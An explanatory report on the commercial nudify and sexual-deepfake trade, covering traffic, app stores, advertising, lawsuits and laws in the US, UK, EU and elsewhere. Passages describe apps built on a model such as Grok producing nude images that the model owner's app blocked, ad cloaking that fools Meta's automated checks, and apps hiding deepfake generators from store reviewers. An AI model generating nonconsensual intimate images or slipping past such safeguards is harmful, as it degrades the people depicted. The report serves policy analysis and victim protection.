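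The sites depend on a small number of ordinary technology companies. Cloudflare, which speeds up websites and shields them from attack, serves 104 of the 181. *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions* (Lakatos, July 2025) reviewed 85 sites and found that 62 used Amazon or Cloudflare and 53 let customers log in with a Google account. ISD saw no sign that the infrastructure companies it identified knew they were supporting nudify sites. If a few of these companies stopped serving the sites at the same time, much of the trade would go offline for a while, but operators can move to another supplier quickly.

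Indicator estimated that the trade earned up to $36 million a year, and the 85 sites had about 18.5 million visitors a month. If $36 million is the upper limit for all 85 sites, they earned at most $3 million a month, or about 16 cents per visitor. If every paying customer spent $9.99, only about one visitor in 60 paid. Those customers cover the cost of everyone else's free images, so cutting off payments could also reduce free use.

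It is tempting to line up the published traffic figures and look for a trend.

| Source | Sites counted | Period | Monthly traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphika, in Fortune | 34 services | September 2023 | 24 million visitors |
| Lakatos | 85 sites | First half of 2025 | 18.5 million visitors |
| Indicator | Ten leading sites | October 2025 | Just over 10 million visits |
| ISD | Ten busiest sites | December 2025 to February 2026 | About 54 million visits |
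| ISD | 181 sites | December 2025 to March 2026 | 40.1 million unique visitors |

ISD's top ten sites had about five times as many visits as Indicator's had only two months earlier. The difference is probably due more to the choice of sites than to growth, because ISD also counted face-swap and general editing tools that lacked safeguards. The German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation later counted 38 million visits to its own top ten in October 2026, about 30% below ISD's monthly average, but a different list or method could also explain that gap.

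Comparing the same sites at two dates is more reliable. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* found that traffic to the ten sites it compared rose 4% in the six months to October 2025. Visits to the main address of one well-known service more than doubled, though some visitors may have come from its other addresses or from competitors.

### App stores

In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a US watchdog group, reported finding 55 nudify apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's. Each company removed more than two dozen.

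The Tech Transparency Project then tested whether the stores were leading people to such apps. For *Dangerous by Design*, published in April, its researchers searched for seven terms and tested the top ten results for each, using AI-generated photos of fictional women. They found that 18 of 46 apps in Apple's store and 20 of 49 in Google's could make a woman nude or scantily clad. Both stores ran advertisements for nudify apps and suggested searches that led to more. In all, 31 of the apps had age ratings that allowed minors. Apple then removed 15 apps and Google removed seven.

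According to TTP, the apps in its April report had been downloaded 483 million times and had earned more than $122 million. These totals cover all downloads over each app's lifetime, for any purpose. Many of the apps were general face-swap or photo-editing programs, and most of their users may never have used them to undress anyone. The January report counted 705 million downloads, but it covered a different set of apps, so the lower April figure doesn't indicate a decline.

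Some developers changed their products. Two apps that had produced nudes in January only put the woman in a bikini when TTP retested them. Another app, which ran on xAI's Grok model, produced a topless image, although Grok's own app had blocked similar requests. The other app's developer said he had not known the model could do this and tightened the settings. The safeguards in a model owner's app may not carry over to apps that other companies build on the same model.

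ISD still found nudify apps in both Apple's and Google's app stores in March 2026, but found none when it repeated the searches in June. San Francisco, which was already suing the operators of nudify websites, sent letters to both companies in July.

In November, AI Forensics exposed a network of more than 400 apps and domains disguised as everyday products like language tutors and workout coaches. Loupia's *Des applications IA cachaient des outils de deepfakes sexuels* (2026) describes one app that let users put a Hawaiian shirt on a picture of their cat. Once installed, the app contacted a server that determined whether it showed the harmless version or a hidden sexual deepfake generator. Arriving through one of the network's Facebook or Instagram ads appeared to unlock the hidden version, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nudify Apps Network* (2026). People who found the app by searching the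 store, including reviewers, might see only the harmless version. Apple removed 19 of the apps.

The removals probably kept some people from finding a nudify app by chance or out of curiosity. It is less clear that they led developers to disguise their apps. Meta says it banned the network's operator in 2025, so the operator was already in business before the stores cleaned up their search results.

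### Advertising and search

In June 2025 Meta sued a Hong Kong company that it accused of repeatedly advertising a nudify app on Facebook and Instagram, and promised a wider crackdown. Ads for nudify tools continued to appear on Meta's platforms. Indicator found more than 25,000 in 2025, at least 9,156 of them after September 10. A later check found at least 4,431 that had run since December 4. These counts include only the ads that Indicator found, and there might have been more ads without the crackdown.

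Advertisers have learned to get past Meta's checks. Patane identified four networks of Facebook pages that advertised nudify services between August 2025 and March 2026. The ads used suggestive phrases and censored pictures and avoided words like "undress". Some linked to websites with code designed to show automated checkers a harmless page. One network advertised four different services, so it may have been selling advertising to any operator willing to pay.

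Removing individual pages achieves little against networks that advertise through many of them. Indicator's *Meta ran 4,000 more ads for AI nudifiers* reports that Meta blocked one site's ads after an inquiry, but the reporters then found that the same operator had already run 330 more through other pages. In July 2026, TTP linked thousands of nudify ads to one of Meta's main advertising partners in China. Meta might do better by acting against the companies that place the ads.

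X has a similar problem with free promotion. About 45,000 accounts, very probably automated, posted more than 74,000 messages promoting one service between April 2025 and February 2026. The busiest accounts got almost no response, so the network was less influential than its size suggests.

Even a complete advertising ban would leave most of the trade's traffic in place, because display ads and social media together brought the top ten sites about 6% of their visits. But ads may matter more than that for attracting new customers, since someone who first arrives through an ad can later return directly.

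Search engines send four times as many visitors as the two combined, so they have more influence over the trade. In 2024 Google changed its rankings to make sexual deepfakes of named people harder to find. This helps people whose names strangers search for, but it was not aimed at the tools. In 2025 ISD found that Google, Yahoo and Bing all still linked to nudify tools in their first 20 results. On Bing, a tool was the first result for all three of ISD's test searches, 404 Media reported. ISD's 2026 searches suggest little had changed. Ranking the tools lower would mostly affect people who do not yet have a particular site in mind, because regular customers can search for a site by name.

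### Payments, lawsuits and seizures

Civitai banned AI models of real people under pressure from payment companies because it had other business to protect. A dedicated nudify site has no other business, so it has more reason to find another way to get paid. Cryptocurrency intermediaries and Telegram Stars get around normal payment checks, but both are harder for customers to use than a card. Some customers may give up as a result, but nobody has measured how many.

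In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 popular nudify sites, which had received about 200 million visits in the first half of that year. By June 2025, ten of the sites were offline or had blocked visitors from California, and one company had agreed to pay $100,000. This helped people in California, but customers elsewhere could still use any site that had only blocked the state, and those who lost a site had plenty of others to choose from. A New Jersey teenager also sued the operator of another service in 2025. Like the city, victims who sue first have to find out who owns a site and then get a court order that can be enforced in another country.

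MrDeepFakes closed in May 2025. Its operators said they would not reopen, blaming data loss and the permanent withdrawal of a critical service provider. Days later, Bellingcat and other news organisations published an investigation that linked a Canadian pharmacist to the site. The closure removed a large public archive and the community that had built it, both hard to replace. Indicator counts the closure as progress against the spread of sexual deepfakes, but they remained as easy to make because nudify tools did not depend on MrDeepFakes.

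A change at a single service can also reduce its promotion. *It Takes a Forum* found that Reddit mentions of one popular nudify tool dwindled after its terms of service changed in October 2025. Some of its customers may have moved to another tool, which is easy when the same promoters advertise several.

In 2026 the US Justice Department and the Manhattan District Attorney seized nudify websites. Unlike a block in one state, a seizure can shut an address to visitors everywhere. It works less well against an operator who has other addresses and a copy of the software. To learn whether use fell, investigators would need to track traffic across all of that operator's sites. Nine of the biggest sites were still online on December 2, 2026, the day an EU ban on nudify tools took effect, according to *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026).

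## What the law forbids and what platforms must remove

The EU's ban on nudify tools is a recent kind of law. Legislators first targeted the people who publish sexual deepfakes. Most only later targeted the people who make the images, the companies that sell the tools and the platforms that leave the images online. A country can have strict rules for one of these groups and none for another.

### Publishing and threatening to publish

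In 2019 Virginia extended its "revenge porn" law to faked images, making it a crime to share them in order to coerce, harass or intimidate someone. The same year, California passed a law that let victims sue. By the time Congress acted in 2025, almost every state had at least one law on deepfakes, according to Beck in the newsletter Court Watch. Some of these laws dealt only with elections, and others had gaps. When a student in Aledo, Texas, shared fake nudes of several classmates in 2023, state law covered deepfake videos but not doctored photos.

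The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed on May 19, 2025, made it a federal crime to knowingly publish NCII, real or fake. The Act defines a fake, or "digital forgery", as an intimate image made with AI or other software that a reasonable person could not tell from a real one. An obvious fake may fall outside this definition, although it can still humiliate the person it depicts. If the victim is an adult, prosecutors must show that she did not consent and that the publisher either intended to harm her or did. Publishing carries a maximum sentence of two years, or three if the victim is a minor. Threatening to publish a forgery carries up to 18 months, or 30 months if it shows a minor.

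In England and Wales, it has been a crime since January 2024 to share an intimate image that "shows or appears to show" someone who has not consented. Prosecutors need not prove that the sharer meant any harm, but proof of intent raises the maximum sentence from six months to two years. Threatening to share such an image is also a crime, even if the image does not exist. EU countries have until June 2027 to make publishing sexual deepfakes a crime, at least where it is likely to cause serious harm.

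In April 2026 James Strahler, a 38-year-old from Ohio, became the first person convicted under the TAKE IT DOWN Act. He had harassed at least six women with real and AI-made images, and sent some to their mothers. He threatened to send fakes to their friends and relatives unless the women gave him real nudes. One victim confided in him as a friend, not knowing he was sending the messages. Local police arrested him and a court ordered him to leave her alone, but three months later one of her colleagues began receiving the images. Prosecutors said he had installed more than 24 AI platforms on his phone and used over 100 AI models on the web.

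404 Media's *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* reports that a judge sentenced Strahler to 15 years in prison in September. He had also pleaded guilty to two counts of cyberstalking and to producing child abuse imagery. Those crimes must account for most of the sentence, because the Act allows only two or three years for publishing a forgery.

Federal prosecutors charged two more men in May 2026. They say one man's page of deepfakes of famous women drew 2.1 million visits, and the other man published about 113 albums showing at least 50 women. Prosecutors have so far chosen to charge people accused of targeting many victims or harassing them persistently. Beck doubts the Act will do as much about isolated cases. A fake nude in a school group chat is more likely to be handled by the school or the local police, and the person who made it is often a child.

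Since 2022, US federal law has let victims sue over real intimate images, and the DEFIANCE Act would extend this right to sexual deepfakes. A victim could claim $150,000, or $250,000 if the deepfake was connected to stalking, harassment or sexual assault. The Senate passed the bill in July 2024, six months after the Taylor Swift deepfakes, but the House did not. The Senate passed it again in January 2026, during the outcry over Grok. The bill will lapse if it has not passed both chambers when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Even with a right to sue, victims would have to find out who made the image, and some makers, such as teenage classmates, are unlikely to be able to pay $150,000.

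### Making and possessing

The TAKE IT DOWN Act does not punish someone who makes a fake nude of an adult without sharing it. In England and Wales, making one has been a crime since February 2026, when the government brought a new offence into force after the Grok episode. Prosecutors do not have to show that the maker wanted to cause distress or share the picture. Asking someone else to make one is also a crime, which covers people who post a woman's photo on a forum for a stranger to turn into a fake nude.

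After the Telegram scandal of 2024, South Korea's parliament removed the requirement that prosecutors prove the maker of a sexual deepfake intended to distribute it, and raised the maximum sentence from five years to seven. It also made it a crime to knowingly possess, buy, store or watch a sexual deepfake, punishable by up to three years in prison.

Australia's federal law, also from 2024, punishes people who send sexual deepfakes over the internet or a phone network. The maximum sentence is six years in prison, or seven if the sender also made the image. The federal parliament's powers cover communications, so it left the states to legislate on making an image without sending it, which is a crime in some states, including Victoria.

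Police will rarely find out about an image that never leaves its maker's phone. A law against creating such images mainly helps when police search the phone for another reason, or when they can prove who made an image but not who posted it.

The law is stricter when the images show children. In the UK it is a crime to make or possess a realistic fake sexual image of a child, whether or not the child exists. US federal law also treats a sexually altered photo of an identifiable child as child pornography. Images of entirely invented children are a harder case in the US. In 2002 the Supreme Court struck down a ban on "virtual" child pornography because it restricted free speech and no real child had been harmed in making the images. Congress responded in 2003 with a law against obscene images of minors, including invented ones. But the Court had ruled in 1969 that people may possess obscene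 material in their own homes.

These rulings came into conflict in *United States v. Anderegg*. In 2024 federal prosecutors accused Steven Anderegg, a Wisconsin man, of using Stable Diffusion to make thousands of obscene images of minors and sending some to a 15-year-old boy. In February 2025 the judge dismissed the charge of possessing the images at home, citing the 1969 ruling, but let the charges of producing and distributing them go ahead. The government appealed to the Seventh Circuit, whose decisions bind federal courts in only three states. The dispute concerns only private possession and does not affect the law on fakes of real children.

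### Supplying the tool

A law against supplying nudify tools lets the authorities act before anyone has used the tool on a victim. The UK's Crime and Policing Act 2026 made it an offence to make or supply what it calls "purported intimate image generators". The Home Office published guidance for police, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), on October 15. Many operators hide their identity or live abroad, which remains a problem for British police, as it was for San Francisco's lawyers.

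Minnesota legislators voted 197 to 1 to pass the first US state ban on nudify tools, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge denies X.AI's attempt to stop Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026). The Next Web's *Judge denies xAI's bid to block Minnesota's ban on nudify apps* reports that the ban took effect on August 1, 2026, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued to stop it, accepting that the state probably has a compelling interest in preventing non-consensual nudes but arguing that the law also punishes AI companies for helping people make lawful satire. Its complaint included joke pictures of a scantily dressed Donald Trump and of Elon Musk, according to MPR News (2026).

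In July and again in September, a federal judge refused to suspend Minnesota's nudification law, finding that xAI had not shown it would suffer irreparable harm while the case continued. He did not decide whether the law violates the First Amendment (MLex, *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law*, 2026), so xAI could still win.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amends the EU's AI Act to prohibit AI systems that make realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. It also prohibits systems that generate child sexual abuse material. A company breaks the rule if it puts a system intended for either purpose on the market. It can also break the rule with a general image generator if such output is foreseeable and reproducible "without requiring significant technical modification"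 and the company lacks adequate safeguards. A user breaks the rule only by trying to make the prohibited material, not by producing it accidentally.

The ban does not apply to cartoons or to pictures in which the intimate parts are covered. An app that puts a woman in a bikini against her will does not break it, though it may break some other law. Much of what Grok produced in January would therefore have been outside the ban, as would the two apps that switched from nudes to bikinis before the Tech Transparency Project retested them. The narrow wording makes the ban easier to defend against objections like xAI's, but it leaves out images that many victims find degrading.

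The regulation lists possible safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training a model to refuse, filtering requests and results, and acting on reports of abuse. To be adequate, safeguards must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the abuse or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. These requirements are easier to apply to a hosted model than to an open-weight one, so what corrections are reasonable depends partly on how the model was released. Developers will also be responsible for much less if adding a LoRA counts as a "significant technical modification". It might count because it changes what the model can depict, but downloading a LoRA takes no technical skill.

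A tool intended for making nudes must have a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person depicted. Mantzarlis found that most of the big nudify sites seem to rely on tick boxes and pop-up warnings. A ticked box seems unlikely to satisfy this requirement, because it shows only that the customer claims to have consent.

The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for most companies and whichever is lower for small and medium-sized ones (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A nudify company with a turnover of €5 million could therefore be fined at most €350,000, which it might treat as a business cost. Indicator estimated that the whole trade earned at most $36 million a year, so most operators probably qualify for the lower limit. Authorities can also force a system off the market, which may worry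 operators more than the fine.

National authorities and the European Commission's AI Office jointly enforce the ban. When the ban took effect on December 2, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta how they keep nudify apps from spreading through their services, according to its *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*. It also published draft guidelines that day on applying the ban, with comments open until January 8, 2027. Companies therefore have to comply before they know exactly how the Commission will interpret the rules.

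That afternoon, nine of the ten most visited nudify sites were still available in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026). The German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation had checked them for Green members of the European Parliament. The tenth site, whose terms were governed by Estonian law, appeared to be offline. Mantzarlis gives the same result for Germany and Italy, but his co-author, Benjamin Shultz, also writes for Agora, so this is probably the same research. The ten sites had 6.3 million visits from the EU in October, about a sixth of their worldwide traffic.

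Mantzarlis and Shultz also tried ten sites with a realistic AI-generated picture of a person who does not exist. None rejected it because of its content, and six produced a nude for free. This suggests the sites do little checking, but it does not prove they broke the law, because the ban protects only identifiable people. To prove a violation without creating a new victim, regulators would need to see how the sites process photos or test them with pictures donated by volunteers. One day is too short to judge whether the ban works. If the same sites are still available in a few months, that will be much stronger evidence of weak enforcement.

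### Failing to remove

Since May 19, 2026, the TAKE IT DOWN Act has required American social networks to offer people a clear way to request the removal of sexual deepfakes of themselves. The request must be in writing and include the person's signature, which may be electronic, their contact details, the location of the image, and a good-faith statement that it was published without their consent. They do not have to prove that the image is fake, because the same rule covers real images. They can also authorise someone else to send the request.

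The network then has 48 hours to remove the image and any identical copies it knows about. If it does not, she can report it to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (FTC, 2026) explains the procedure. The FTC can seek penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. According to its notice on the start of enforcement, it also expects platforms to let people track their requests, for example by issuing a report number. The Act does not let her sue the network, so she depends on the FTC to pursue the case.

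She must also send a separate request to every other site that has the picture. Hash matching can save some of this work. StopNCII, a free service for adults run by the British charity SWGfL, uses the victim's own phone or computer to compute a short code, called a hash, from the picture. Only the hash leaves the device, so nobody at StopNCII sees the image. Participating companies compare the hash with those of pictures on their services and can remove any match. Under-18s in Britain can use Report Remove for the same purpose.

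An ordinary hash changes completely if someone alters a single pixel, so these systems use a kind that changes only slightly after small edits. PDQ, a widely used method that Meta developed, shrinks the picture, discards the colour and records the broad pattern of light and dark as 256 ones and zeros. Saving the picture at a different size might change a few of them, while two unrelated pictures usually differ in about 128. Platforms commonly treat up to 31 differences as a match. Heavy cropping can shift the pattern enough to exceed that limit, and the system then fails to match the copy. A platform could raise the limit to catch more altered copies, but it would also flag more unrelated pictures.

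Hash matching also cannot catch newly made deepfakes. Anyone with the original photo can make another fake in minutes, and the new image will have its own hash. The victim needs a copy of each picture to create its hash, and sites outside the scheme do not check for matches. The Act does not fill these gaps, because it requires platforms to remove only identical copies.

On May 20, 2026, the FTC sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer nudify tools, saying they appeared to have no process for removal requests. It had already sent reminders to 15 large technology companies, including Meta, Reddit and X, according to its announcement. It is debatable whether a nudify site is a "covered platform" under the Act. According to the warning letter (FTC, 2026), the term covers services open to the public that mainly host users' content, or that regularly "publish, curate, host, or make available"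 NCII. A nudify site makes such images available, but usually only to the customer who ordered them. The FTC wrote that its staff had "reason to believe" the Act applied, but that this was not a formal determination.

Even if the FTC is right, the removal rule poorly suits these sites. A victim can hardly ask a site to remove an image that only her classmate has seen. The rule would help more with nudify sites that display the images their customers generate in a public gallery.

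The UK now has a 48-hour removal limit as well, while EU law sets no fixed deadline, according to Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) in *Targeted and Ignored*. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 MEPs and found 50 "depicted in or associated with" sexual deepfakes. Of these, 46 were women, about one in six of the women in the parliament. Only eight, all women, had manipulated sexual images of them online at the time. Another 22 appeared on pages that put a link to a nudify tool beside their portrait or biography. A removal deadline would do little about these pages, which may not contain any sexual image. Shultz and colleagues want the EU to extend its ban to them, and to make search engines drop every result from a website that the authorities have seized.

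The House passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act by 409 votes to 2, but digital rights groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, objected to the removal rule. They fear people will use false requests to get lawful material taken down, as already happens with copyright claims. US copyright law gives users a formal way to contest the removal of their posts, but the TAKE IT DOWN Act does not. Trump added to the worry by saying he would use the law himself. Even the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which campaigns for victims, warned that false reports could overwhelm platforms and that companies friendly with the government might feel free to ignore real ones.

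Supporters reply that the rule covers only intimate images, and that anyone requesting removal must sign the request and act in good faith. They also stress speed. In the Aledo case, the fake nudes stayed on Snapchat for months, until Senator Ted Cruz contacted the company, which removed them within an hour. Cruz, who later introduced the bill, argued that victims should not need a senator to intervene.

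The critics are right that the Act encourages platforms to remove lawful images. A platform risks a penalty if it wrongly keeps an image online, but the Act protects it from liability if it removes a lawful one in good faith. With only 48 hours to decide, a cautious company will remove any image it is unsure about. This is reasonable for most sexual pictures, because a few days offline usually harms the person who posted one far less than a few more days online harms a victim. It is worse for adult performers, who may lose income because of a malicious request, and for journalists reporting on a public figure. A right of appeal after removal would help them without making victims wait.

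The Act is harder to apply to encrypted messaging. It exempts email but has no clear exemption for private messages, and a company that cannot read its users' messages cannot search them for an image. Critics fear that services will weaken their encryption to comply. The company could still act on a picture that someone in the conversation reports, since that person can pass on a readable copy. But this does not help a victim who is not in the group chat where her picture is circulating.
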